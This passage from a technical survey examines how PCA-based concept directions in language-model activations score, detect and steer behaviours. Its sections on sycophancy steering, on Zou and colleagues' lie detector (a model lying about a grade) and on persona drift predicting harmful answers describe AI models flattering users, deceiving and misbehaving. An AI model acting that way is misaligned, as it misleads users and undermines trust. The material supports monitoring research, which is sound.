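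Vector length still affects raw dot products, and it varies for reasons unrelated to the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the standard deviation of length as a percentage of its mean. At the last token of the prompt, this was between 6% and 9% in six of the models, so dot products and cosines would usually rank texts similarly in those models. In Gemma-2-9B it was 53%. When they pooled all the tokens of the prompt, it rose to between 100% and 479%, with the first token in Llama and Qwen models contributing disproportionately long vectors. A threshold set on dot products at the last token should be checked before it is used at other positions.

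### From a score to a decision

A coordinate of zero marks the average of the reference texts, which need not be the best boundary between polite and rude. In the earlier example, the two class averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5. If only one reference text in ten is polite, the overall mean is 0.2 from the rude average. With normally distributed coordinates, about a third of the rude texts would then score above zero. The threshold should instead be set using labelled texts that were not used to estimate the subspace, taking into account how common the concept will be and how serious each kind of error is.

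The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate positive texts from negative ones without requiring a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three polite texts score 3, 1 and 0.5, and two rude ones score 0.8 and −3. The polite text scores higher in five of the six polite–rude pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and one below 0.5 means that negative texts tend to score higher than positive ones.

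The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring positive scores or stretching the top of the scale doesn't change it. It compares polite texts only with rude ones, so scores with a perfect AUC may still not show which of two polite requests is more polite.

The choice of negative examples matters as much as the statistic. Park, Lee and Shim trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe phrases from general harmless ones. On new phrases, it caught 94.5% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the general harmless ones. But it flagged 27.0% of harmless phrases on neighbouring subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies. The same difficulty arises when a threshold on a projection score replaces the classifier.

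The practical effect is large when unsafe text is rare. If one prompt in a hundred were unsafe, then at those rates about 22% of flagged prompts would be unsafe if the harmless prompts were general ones, but only about 3% if they all came from neighbouring subjects.

Scoring texts unrelated to the concept is a useful precaution. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), which simulates conflict between groups of language-model agents, projects held-out stories onto its threat directions and compares stories with a threat, stories without one, and unrelated controls. The controls could show whether a direction follows some general feature of storytelling instead of threat.

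Another way to get a meaningful zero is to compare each text with both phrases in a matched pair. The safeguard in *Keep It CALM* takes a prompt's cosine with an unsafe phrase and subtracts its cosine with the harmless counterpart, so a positive margin means the prompt is closer to the unsafe phrase. Zou and colleagues' tests of probability and risk needed no threshold, since the task was to say which of two descriptions had more of the property.

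A researcher must also decide whether to score tokens or whole texts. Averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average vector for a signed coordinate, but not for lengths or energy ratios. If one token is at (3, 0, 4) and another at (−3, 0, 4), the average projection length is 3, but the average vector (0, 0, 4) has projection length 0.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a short passage that scores very differently from the rest. If a message has 95 tokens at a politeness coordinate of 1 and a five-token insult at −9, its average is 0.5, so it would count as mildly polite. Zou and colleagues scored honesty token by token, and at many layers, which shows where in a response the score changes. This creates many more chances for a false alarm, so a threshold for single tokens needs its own calibration.

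### Energy ratios for sycophancy

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* uses the energy ratio as a classification score to choose a layer and a number of components for steering. The reported AUCs are 0.94, 0.85 and 0.83 on three open-weight models.

The subspace comes from 200 pairs of prompts, each built from a multiple-choice question. Both prompts state a user's opinion and end with "Answer: (A)". In the sycophantic prompt, option A is the one the user favours. In the honest prompt, the user favours a different option, and option A is the one the model chose when no user had expressed an opinion. The paper applies PCA to the centred differences between the two prompts' activations, then computes the energy ratio of each activation separately.

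| Model | Layer and components chosen | AUC | Median AUC over all settings | Average ratio, sycophantic | Average ratio, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25, 100 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25, 100 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20, 150 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

According to the appendix, these AUCs were computed on the same 200 pairs used to fit the subspace, and each reported value is the highest from a grid of 16 settings for Qwen and Llama, or 28 for Gemma. This is an acceptable way to pick a setting for a later experiment, which was its purpose in the paper, but the resulting AUCs are poor evidence of how well the ratio would detect sycophancy in new prompts.

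The number of components made little difference in Qwen, where all four options at layer 25 gave an AUC of 0.93 or 0.94. The layer mattered much more, since the AUC at layer 27 was only 0.57.

The training pairs also differ from new text in their residuals. A subspace with 200 components contains all 200 centred differences, so the two activations in a training pair have the same residual, apart from one vector that is the same for every pair. Two new prompts would generally differ outside the subspace as well. With 100 components, the effect is weaker but still present.

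Although the ratio is unsigned, it can separate sycophantic from honest prompts, probably because of how the paper defines the reference mean μ. μ is the average difference between paired activations, but it is subtracted from single activations. The average difference is generally far from the average activation, so the reference point is off-centre, as in the last two rows of the first table. The class whose vectors align more closely with the subspace then gets the higher ratio.

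The class with the higher average ratio may not be the same everywhere. In Gemma, it was the honest prompts at layer 20 but the sycophantic prompts at layer 31. The AUCs at layer 31 were between 0.39 and 0.42, so a user who applied the layer 20 rule "a high ratio means honest" there would do worse than chance.

Even a held-out AUC would leave some doubt about what the ratio measures. The user names option A in every sycophantic prompt and another option in every honest one, while the answer is always A. A model that only registered whether the answer repeats the user's letter could produce the same separation. The average ratios differ by only 0.04 to 0.08, so the scores can be informative about the class even when they are close together.

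### Following a persona through a conversation

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses signed coordinates to measure how far a chat model has moved from its usual persona as a helpful assistant. The study covers Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under each of five prompts per role. An automatic judge identified the responses in which the model had taken on the role. For each role, they averaged the activations over all response tokens, then centred the averages and ran PCA on them. The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The model's default responses lay close to the evaluator and consultant end of this component, but well inside the range of the next nine.

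The axis they went on to use is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors, rather than the first principal component. Its cosine with that component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. They recommend using this difference for other models because PCA might put some other contrast first. They used PCA to discover that the contrast was prominent, then used labels to fix the direction.

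To follow a conversation, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and projected the average onto the axis. For each of four subjects, other language models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

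The user's latest message was the best predictor of the score. An embedding of that message explained 53–77% of the variance in the next response's position, but only 10% in its change from the previous response. This fits the paper's conclusion that the model responds mainly to the latest message. It also raises the possibility that the score partly reflects subject and tone, since a reply about grief would differ from one about code in any persona.

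Another experiment reduces that worry by holding the topic fixed. Lu and colleagues gave the models 275 role prompts with the same ten harmless questions, measured the position of each response, and then asked 440 harmful questions. The further the first response lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered harmfully. The correlations had absolute values of 0.39–0.52, so position explained roughly 15–27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers.

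A position near the assistant end predicts harmless answers more reliably than a position far from it predicts harmful ones. Models near that end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it only sometimes did. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far out, but the demon was more harmful. The coordinate measures how far a model departs from the assistant persona, but not how harmful that departure is.

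The same work also shows how to set a threshold by its consequences. Lu and colleagues wanted a minimum projection below which they would push the activation back towards the assistant. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in a set of 912,000 responses, and chose the 25th because it best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving performance on standard tests. A different mixture of roles and default responses would have put the 25th percentile at a different value.

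### More of the concept, or more confidence

A large score could mean that a text is very polite, or only that its politeness is obvious. The two are easy to confuse because a classifier's confidence rises with the signed coordinate even when the concept is all-or-nothing.

Suppose every text is either polite or rude, with nothing in between. The coordinates of polite texts have an average of 1, those of rude texts an average of −1, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm of the odds that a text at coordinate z is polite is

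2z / 0.5² = 8z.

A text that scores 0.25 has an 88% probability of being polite, and one that scores 1 has a 99.97% probability. The second score is four times as high, but the second text is no more polite, because all polite texts in this example are equally polite and their scores differ only through noise. A high AUC from sorting texts into two classes does not show whether the differences among polite texts' scores are noise or measure how polite each text is.

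Zou and colleagues' lie detector illustrates the difficulty. In one scenario, a student has secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade of D−. The model answered honestly. When the researchers added that the student could not afford a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly. They write that its intensity "directly corresponds to the increased tendency to lie". But a tendency is a probability, and the comparison is between an honest response and a lie, so it does not show that a serious lie scores higher than a small one.

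Better evidence comes from properties that vary by degree. Zou and colleagues tested probability and risk, while Bolukbasi and colleagues and Schramowski and colleagues compared coordinates with human ratings. In these cases, a larger coordinate tended to go with more of the property.

The prompt may explain some of this success. Zou and colleagues' template prompts the model for the amount of a property, so the coordinate may reflect the model's estimate of that amount. Without such a prompt, the model may be less likely to represent the amount at the last token of a text.

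The decisive test for politeness would check whether the scores follow people's ratings of how polite each text is, using only texts that readers agree are polite. These would need to include requests with many conventional markers, such as "Please, please send me the file, thank you so much", and tactful requests with few, such as "Whenever suits you, and no trouble if it doesn't." If the scores rose with the number of markers but did not follow the ratings, they would measure how easy the politeness is to recognise.

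Premise 3 is therefore plausible as a claim about order when the scores are signed coordinates and someone has checked them against graded judgements of the concept. Even this claim fails for projection lengths and energy ratios, unless the sign comes from elsewhere, because a very rude text can score as high as a very polite one. None of these experiments shows that equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in the concept, so a request with a coordinate of 6 is not necessarily twice as polite as one with a coordinate of 3.

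## The residual: what lies outside the subspace

A signed coordinate uses only the part of a vector that lies in the concept subspace. If a model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions and the subspace has ten, the other 4,086 dimensions have no effect on the score. The residual component is the part of the text's vector in those other dimensions. Premise 4 is that this residual contains little information about the concept.

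Let h be the embedding of a text, μ the reference mean and P the projection onto a subspace. The residual is

r = (I − P)(h − μ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Researchers use this formula for four purposes, and the subspace they project out depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | Formula | Subspace behind P |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the subspace contains the concept | Accuracy of a classifier trained on r | The concept |
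| Measure how unlike the examples a text is | ‖r‖², the squared length of r | The main variation among the examples |
| Produce a vector without the concept | μ + r | The concept |
| Prepare a centred data matrix X for PCA | X(I − P), followed by PCA | Nuisance variation |

The cleaned vector μ + r gives every text the average coordinates in the subspace. In the earlier example with three axes and a mean of zero, the polite text at (3, 0, 4) and the rude one at (−3, 0, 4) both become (0, 0, 4). Some researchers subtract Ph from h instead, which sets the coordinates to zero rather than to their average. The two versions differ by the constant vector Pμ, which a linear classifier can offset with its bias term. The difference may matter if the vector goes back into a language model, because zero may be far from the coordinates the model normally produces.

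### Distance from the examples

A long residual can be a sign that a score is an extrapolation. A text at (3, 0, 40) has the same politeness coordinate as one at (3, 0, 4), but its residual is ten times as long. If none of the example texts had a residual longer than 6, they give little reason to trust the first text's score of 3. The coordinate has to be checked separately, because a text at (30, 0, 4) has an ordinary residual but a coordinate far outside the usual range.

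The threshold should come from texts that were not used to estimate the subspace. PCA fits its directions to the example texts, so their residuals are shorter than those of new texts from the same source. If the subspace includes every direction PCA can extract from the examples, their residuals are zero.

*Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments on detecting texts unlike a classifier's training data. In transformer classifiers, these unfamiliar texts differed from familiar ones mainly in the residual, so removing the top principal components made them easier to detect. This worked less well in convolutional networks because the low-variance directions contained too much information about the familiar texts.

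Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, use the residual while training a model to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of wrong answers less likely. But a wrong answer often contains many correct steps, and penalising those steps can make right answers less likely too. ResRL reduces the penalty on tokens whose activations resemble those in right answers:

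1. Take the activations of tokens in right answers from the next-to-last hidden layer, normalise them and subtract their average.
2. Run PCA on a sample of them and keep the top k directions.
3. For each token in a wrong answer, compute ‖r‖²/d, where d is the number of entries in the vector.
4. Convert this number into a weight between a fixed minimum and 1, relative to the other residuals for the same problem, and multiply the token's penalty by it.

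The reasoning behind the third step is geometric. If a vector y lies in the subspace, its dot product with any vector x depends only on the projection of x, so

|x · y| ≤ ‖y‖ √(‖x‖² − ‖r‖²).

A longer residual therefore lowers the upper bound on the overlap between x and y. The overlap matters because, in the model's output layer, how much training on one token affects another depends partly on the dot product of their vectors. However, the derivation applies to the vectors that enter the output layer, and ResRL takes its vectors from an earlier layer.

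On six mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.0% with ResRL and 52.1% with a similar method without residual weights. The gains were smaller at 1.7 billion parameters (48.6% against 47.5%) and 8 billion (64.7% against 61.9%). The weights lower the total penalty on wrong answers and also change how it is distributed among tokens. Assigning the same weights to tokens at random would separate these two effects.

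Using 64 directions worked best. Lin and colleagues argue that eight directions covered too little of what right and wrong answers share, whereas 128 or more left many wrong-answer tokens with residuals too small to tell apart. The subspace here describes right answers to one problem, so a long residual means that a token is unlike those answers but does not identify a particular behaviour.

### Removing nuisance directions before PCA

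If text length dominates the variance of a set of polite and rude texts, we can project out a length direction before running PCA so that the first component can't be length. But the projection also removes some politeness unless the length and politeness directions are orthogonal. If the angle between them is θ, it removes a fraction cos²θ of the politeness vector's squared norm.

A correlation in the examples can create this problem even when the model represents the two properties along separate axes. Suppose the first axis is politeness, the second is length, and every text is at 1 or −1 on each. Half the texts are long. Seven in eight long texts are polite, but only one in eight short texts is. The average long text is then at (0.75, 1) and the average short text at (−0.75, −1).

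The line between these averages gives an estimated length direction of n = (0.6, 0.8), but the true length direction is (0, 1). Removing n leaves only the coordinate along (0.8, −0.6).

| Text | Original position | Coordinate after removing n |
|---|---|---|
| Long and polite | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| Short and polite | (1, −1) | 1.4 |
| Long and rude | (−1, 1) | −1.4 |
| Short and rude | (−1, −1) | −0.2 |

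Making a text polite without changing its length now moves it by 1.6 instead of 2, so 64% of the politeness contrast's squared norm remains. Text length also still has an effect, since a long text now scores 1.2 lower than an equally polite short one. Long polite texts and short rude texts, the two most common types, are only 0.4 apart.

The error is in the estimate of n. If the researcher had used long and short versions of the same messages, the two averages would have differed only in length, and removing that difference would have left politeness intact.

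Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, remove a nuisance direction before they look for a toxic subspace. Their method, ProFS, uses pairs of texts, each consisting of a non-toxic passage and a toxic counterpart, and edits the upper layers of a language model:

1. Subtract the embedding of each non-toxic text from that of its toxic counterpart, and stack the differences in a matrix T₀.
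2. Average the non-toxic embeddings to get a vector m, and project its direction out of the differences: T = T₀(I − mmᵀ/‖m‖²).
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of T and keep the top k directions as the toxic subspace, with projection P. They used two directions for GPT-2 and ten for larger models.
4. Replace selected weight matrices W in the model with (I − P)W, so that these parts of the model no longer write along the toxic directions.

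Uppaal and colleagues call the second step "centering", but it doesn't subtract the average difference. It keeps the average contrast between toxic and non-toxic texts, except for the part that lies along m, so ProFS avoids the main danger of centring matched differences.

Judging by the tokens it promotes, the direction m represents very common words and punctuation. It coincides with the first singular vector of T₀, so without the second step, which removes m, the leading "toxic" direction would represent common words. After that step, the first two directions promote swear words and insults, while the third and fourth reflect subjects such as politics.

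In GPT-2, the full method reduced toxicity on a set of provocative prompts from 48.0% to 26.8%. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased only from 29.7 to 32.5. Without the second step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced nonsense. This lower toxicity resulted from damage to the model, so it is not evidence that skipping the step finds a better toxic subspace.

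The second step also has the drawback shown in the two-axis example. According to Uppaal and colleagues' analysis, ProFS can recover only the part of the toxic subspace at right angles to m. If toxic texts differ from others partly along the direction for common words, the edit leaves that part of the difference in the model.

Projecting out nuisance directions does not always help. Kuznetsov and colleagues tried to make a detector of AI-generated text work on new subjects and text generators by removing the parts of the embeddings that seemed to reflect subject and style. Removing directions found by PCA made no significant difference. Removing selected coordinates, or the outputs of selected parts of the model, raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 9% with one model's embeddings and 14% with another's. They suggest that PCA did poorly because a small dataset does not capture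 the full range of real texts.

### Retention and leakage

Testing premise 4 takes three classifiers, one each trained on the projection, the residual and the full embedding. Retention is the accuracy of the first, and leakage is the accuracy of the second. Naowarat and colleagues compare both with the accuracy on the full embedding and with a baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If the subspace contained the concept perfectly, retention would equal the full-embedding accuracy and leakage would equal the baseline.

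They tested this on short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders, using one BERT vector per biography. They estimated each subspace on one part of the data, trained the classifiers on a second part and measured their accuracy on a third. The table gives the results in per cent for three estimators and a random subspace. One of the estimators, LEACE, is designed to remove a concept from embeddings.

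| Subspace | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 |

A classifier on the full embedding reached 99.1% for gender and 74.7% for profession. Always guessing the most common label gave 53.5% and 30.0%.

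The subspace from logistic regression predicted gender almost perfectly, but a new classifier did almost as well on what remained after removing it. Centroid PCA, which uses the line between the two genders' average vectors, retained just as much information about gender and left far less outside its subspace. The embedding contains redundant information about gender, so several different subspaces can each be enough to predict it. High retention therefore does not justify calling any of them "the" gender subspace.

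Two directions can have the same retention but very different leakage. For example, suppose the average polite text is at (1, 1), the average rude text is at (−1, −1), and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 along the first axis and 0.6 along the second.

- The best linear classifier relies mostly on the less noisy first axis and uses the direction (0.97, 0.24). Its accuracy is over 99.9%. If we remove this direction, the class averages are still 1.46 apart, and a new classifier reaches 89%.
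- The line between the averages has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and gives an accuracy of about 99.9%. If we remove it, the averages coincide, and a linear classifier can do no better than chance.

The best direction for classification depends on the noise as well as on the difference between the class averages. Removing that direction leaves part of the difference in place unless the two are parallel.

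The same reasoning applies to PCA on pooled texts. In the earlier example, where polite texts were also longer, the first component was roughly (0.23, 0.97) and mostly represented length. If the coordinates were normally distributed, retention in that one-dimensional subspace would be about 66% and leakage about 91%, so the concept would be easier to read outside the subspace than inside it. Naowarat and colleagues did not measure leakage for ordinary PCA, so their good results for centroid PCA, which uses the labels, do not extend to it.

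Centroid PCA did worse after BERT was fine-tuned to predict professions. Its gender retention fell to 73.6% and its leakage rose to 66.6%, while a classifier on the full embedding still reached 96.1%.

Leakage is also easy to underestimate. In a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to estimate a subspace for the identity of the speaker. When they estimated the subspace and trained the classifier on the same recordings, leakage was 2.7%, no better than guessing the most common speaker. When they estimated the subspace from 40 other speakers, leakage was 54.4%. Low leakage on the data used to fit the subspace is therefore weak evidence for premise 4.

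All these figures come from linear classifiers. Making the averages of two classes equal does not make the classes identical. If polite texts were widely spread around the common average and rude ones lay close to it, a classifier that used distance from the average could still separate them.

A projection score can be reliable even when leakage is high. If retention is close to the accuracy on the full embedding, the residual mostly repeats information in the score, and a low score is good evidence that the concept is absent in texts like those tested. This may not hold for other texts. In most office emails, a direction that reflects "please" and "thank you" might agree with a residual that reflects tact, but the two would disagree on a tactful request that uses neither phrase. High leakage is a more immediate problem for anyone who wants to remove the concept.

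### Gender in word vectors

Word embeddings provide an early example. After Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction, they removed the component along it from words that should be neutral, such as the names of occupations, but not from words whose meaning includes gender, such as "grandmother". "Nurse" and "engineer" then both had a gender coordinate of zero.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that word embeddings keep much of their gender information after the gender direction is removed. Words that had leaned towards the same gender still lay close together, and a classifier could still tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours were still other stereotypically female words.

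This case is closer than the BERT experiment to the PCA method, because the direction came from PCA on matched differences. The ten pairs contrasted explicitly gendered words such as "she" and "he". Stereotypes also involve associations between occupations, personality traits and activities, and those pairs did not require such associations to lie along the same direction. A politeness subspace estimated from requests with and without "please" could miss other forms of courtesy in the same way.

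### Scaling the projection and the residual

Classifiers show where information about a concept is available, but the model may not use it. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* changes the two parts of the activation and observes the effect on behaviour. It takes its subspace from the 200 matched pairs of sycophantic and honest prompts described earlier. While the model writes an answer, the method replaces each token's activation h at one layer with

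h̃ = μ + β²P(h − μ) + β(I − P)(h − μ).

With β = 1, nothing changes. With β = 0.5, the projection shrinks to a quarter of its size and the residual to half. With β = 1.8, the projection grows by a factor of 3.24 and the residual by 1.8. Raising β therefore increases the subspace's share of the centred activation.

The paper tests six values of β on three models and three sets of questions in which a user states an opinion. An answer counts as sycophantic if it matches the user's wrong option, and as honest if it matches the right one. Honesty generally rose with β, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine combinations of model and dataset, where 1 would mean that honesty rose at every step. Honesty averaged 13.5 percentage points above normal at the best β for each combination and 18.0 points below normal at the worst.

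The best of the four alternative methods, which puts worked examples in the prompt, had a correlation of 0.46. Chance does not plausibly explain a correlation of 0.92, because if honesty were unrelated to β, an average over nine independent combinations would have a standard deviation of only about 0.15 around zero.

It is less clear why the method works. Scaling enlarges or shrinks a coordinate without changing its sign, so it cannot by itself turn a sycophantic activation into an honest one. The paper acknowledges that the intervention does not depend on the signs of the components, and makes no claim about the mechanism.

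The mean may be part of the explanation. As in the paper's energy ratio, μ is the average difference between sycophantic and honest activations, not an average activation. Expanding the formula gives

h̃ = β²Ph + β(I − P)h − (β² − 1)Pμ − (β − 1)(I − P)μ.

The last two terms push the activation from the sycophantic average towards the honest one when β is above 1, and the other way when β is below 1. Adding or subtracting an average difference is a standard steering method, and here the direction of the push matches the observed effect. But the terms may be too small to matter, and steering with the average difference alone had a correlation of only −0.12 in the paper's comparison. Repeating the experiment with μ set to zero, or to the average of ordinary activations, would show how much the two terms contribute.

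The paper also varies the method one part at a time.

| Version | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Full method: β² for the projection, β for the residual | 0.92 |
| β^1.5 and β^0.5 | 0.48 |
| β^1.5 and β | 0.32 |
| β^2.5 and β | 0.14 |
| β^2.5 and β^0.5 | −0.03 |
| Projection only | −0.21 |
| Residual only | 0.18 |
| Another layer | 0.18 |
| Another number of components | 0.09 |

The paper concludes that every part of the design is essential, but the relationship weakens so much when the exponents change slightly that it could also reflect a lucky choice of settings. It is somewhat reassuring that the method, with the same subspace and mean, also worked on two sets of open-ended questions, with an average correlation of 0.94 across six combinations of model and dataset. Each combination had only 30 questions, and the paper treats the result as indicative.

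According to the paper, the residual is needed because it compensates for noise in the subspace. The projection-only version is weak evidence for this. At β = 1.8, Llama's answers on two of the datasets were neither honest nor sycophantic, but a model that keeps only 100 directions out of several thousand has probably lost much of the question, so it may fail to answer regardless of where sycophancy is represented.

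The residual-only version bears more directly on premise 4 because, by the paper's definition, it deletes the projection. If sycophancy depended mainly on the subspace, deleting the projection should change the behaviour considerably. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers for unsteered models and for this version at β = 1.2, one of the two tested values closest to 1.

| Dataset | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, residual only | Qwen, unsteered | Qwen, residual only | Llama, unsteered | Llama, residual only |
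|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about language tasks | 61.0 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Feedback | 25.0 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| Mathematics | 57.1 | 30.0 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 34.1 | 18.2 |

In six of the nine cases, the rate changed by three percentage points or less. Sycophancy fell substantially only for Gemma and Llama in mathematics, and it rose for Gemma on the feedback questions. At β = 0.8, which is equally close to 1, only four of the nine rates stayed within three points, and Gemma's rate in mathematics again fell the most, to 28.6%. Taken at face value, these figures contradict premise 4 for this subspace, because most of the behaviour remained without it.

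It is surprising, though, that the models still answered so normally, because the projection accounted for about half of the squared length of the centred activation at the token where the paper measured it. If the code left the projection at its normal size instead of deleting it, the small changes would show only that changing the residual's length by a fifth has little effect, and would not count against premise 4.

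## Comparison with methods that use the labels directly

PCA uses labels only to prepare its input and to fix the sign of each component. Other estimators fit the direction itself to the labels. In most published tests, these estimators detect concepts more accurately than PCA, sometimes by a wide margin. PCA is nearly as accurate when its input is matched pairs, and can still be the better choice when labels are scarce.

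### Six supervised estimators

As before, g is the gap between the class averages, Σ_w is the covariance within the classes, and Σ is the total covariance. The rows of X are the centred embeddings x.

| Estimator | Formula | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | w = g | The direction runs from the average rude text to the average polite one. |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | w ∝ Σ_w⁻¹g | It starts from the gap and gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. |
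| Logistic regression | Minimise Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))), with labels yᵢ = ±1 | The direction makes the observed labels as probable as possible, and texts near the boundary count most. |
| Partial least squares (PLS), first component | w ∝ Xᵀy, with y centred | Coordinates along w have the largest possible covariance with the labels. |
| LEACE, for two classes | x′ = x − g(gᵀΣ⁻¹x)/(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) | This is the smallest average change to the embeddings that leaves a linear classifier nothing to use. |
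| Recursive feature machine (RFM) | M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ | The top eigenvectors of M are the directions in which a small change most alters the prediction of a nonlinear model f. |

With two classes, the first PLS component is the difference of class means, g. If a share p of n texts is polite, the centred labels are 1 − p for polite texts and −p for rude ones, and Xᵀy equals np(1 − p)g. PLS gives a different direction when the labels are graded, such as politeness ratings from 1 to 7. It can also extract further components, each from what the earlier ones leave unexplained. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* points out that PLS may need several components even when the rating depends on a single direction, because the entries of the embeddings are correlated. The number of PLS components can therefore exceed the number of dimensions in the concept.

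LEACE measures a text's position along Σ⁻¹g, which is parallel to the LDA direction, and then moves the text along g by an amount that makes the two class averages equal.

The RFM is the only nonlinear method in the table. As Beaglehole and colleagues describe it, the algorithm first fits a kernel ridge regression, which predicts a text's label from its similarity to each training text. It then computes the matrix M from the gradients of that prediction and uses M to redefine similarity, so that differences along the directions that most affect the prediction count for more. It repeats these steps a few times, then takes the top eigenvectors of M as concept directions.

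### The two-axis example again

In the earlier example, where the first principal component of the pooled texts is the style axis, the class averages are 2 apart on the politeness axis. The variance within each class is 0.25 on the politeness axis and 3 on the style axis.

The two averages have the same style, so g = (2, 0). The difference of means therefore points along the politeness axis, however much style varies. LDA divides each entry of g by the within-class variance along that axis, which gives (2/0.25, 0/3) = (8, 0). This vector points in the same direction as g.

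The two methods give different answers in the version where the second axis is length and polite texts are longer, so that g = (2, 1). The accuracies below assume normally distributed coordinates, equally common classes and a threshold halfway between the averages.

| Method | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on pooled texts | (0.23, 0.97) | 66% |
| Difference of means | (0.89, 0.45) | 89% |
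| LDA | (1.00, 0.04) | 98% |

The difference of means includes length because polite texts are longer on average, whereas LDA gives length little weight because it varies so much within each class.

This advantage depends on a good estimate of Σ_w⁻¹. With 500 texts and vectors of 2,048 numbers, the estimated Σ_w has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to the estimate. The larger the multiple, the closer the LDA direction comes to the difference of means.

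Logistic regression behaves similarly. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares detectors of harmful requests. With 100 training examples per class, every regularisation strength gave a cross-validated AUC of about 1, so cross-validation gave no basis for choosing between them. At the strongest regularisation, the learned direction was almost identical to the difference of means, with a cosine of at least 0.999. With 2,000 examples, the learned direction did better on the paper's pooled test, with an AUC of 0.806 compared with 0.741 for the difference of means.

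### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, is the broadest comparison, covering 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma models. Its test set includes deliberately difficult negative examples, which use a word related to the concept in another sense. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four layers, and F1 at layer 10 of the smaller model, first with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and then with about 1% positives. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are positive and the share of positive texts that the method flags.

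| Method | AUC | F1, balanced | F1, 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.918 | 0.711 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.675 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.881 | 0.529 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.778 | 0.183 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.770 | 0.163 |

The F1 scores on balanced data make PCA look better than it is, since labelling every text positive would already give 0.67. When positive texts are rare, PCA and LAT are close to useless in this test.

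However, AxBench uses few of the steps that can help PCA. It applies PCA to positive examples only, although Wu and colleagues report that adding the negative ones made no significant difference. Its version of LAT randomly pairs token vectors from ordinary responses, without using a template to ask about the concept, and random pairs have roughly the same principal directions as pooled texts. The paper also describes no step for using labels to choose signs in either method, so wrong signs may explain some of the shortfall.

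The supervised scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 without using the model's activations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept list is skewed towards concepts tied to particular tokens.

Matched pairs almost close the gap. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the difference of means with uncentred PCA on pair differences, for 17 concepts in six models. It used the same training texts, test texts and layer for both. The difference of means was better by only 0.007 AUC at one choice of layer and 0.005 at another. The paper explains why. Uncentred PCA finds the top eigenvector of

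cov(δ) + ggᵀ,

where δ is the difference within a pair. When the squared length of g is large compared with the variance of the differences in any direction, that eigenvector is nearly parallel to g. PCA performs well here because the researcher has already used the labels to form and order the pairs. Computing the average directly is simpler, and its sign is never in doubt.

### Hallucinations, toxicity and transfer

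Beaglehole and colleagues tested LAT against supervised detectors on Llama-3.1-8B. The results below are from the 2025 version of their work, which later appeared in *Science* (MIT News, February 2026). The main task was to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements) in the question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark. In the transfer task, they applied the directions from question answering to more general examples.

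| Detector | HaluEval accuracy (%) | Transfer accuracy (%) | Transfer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 77.3 | 80.1 | 0.629 |
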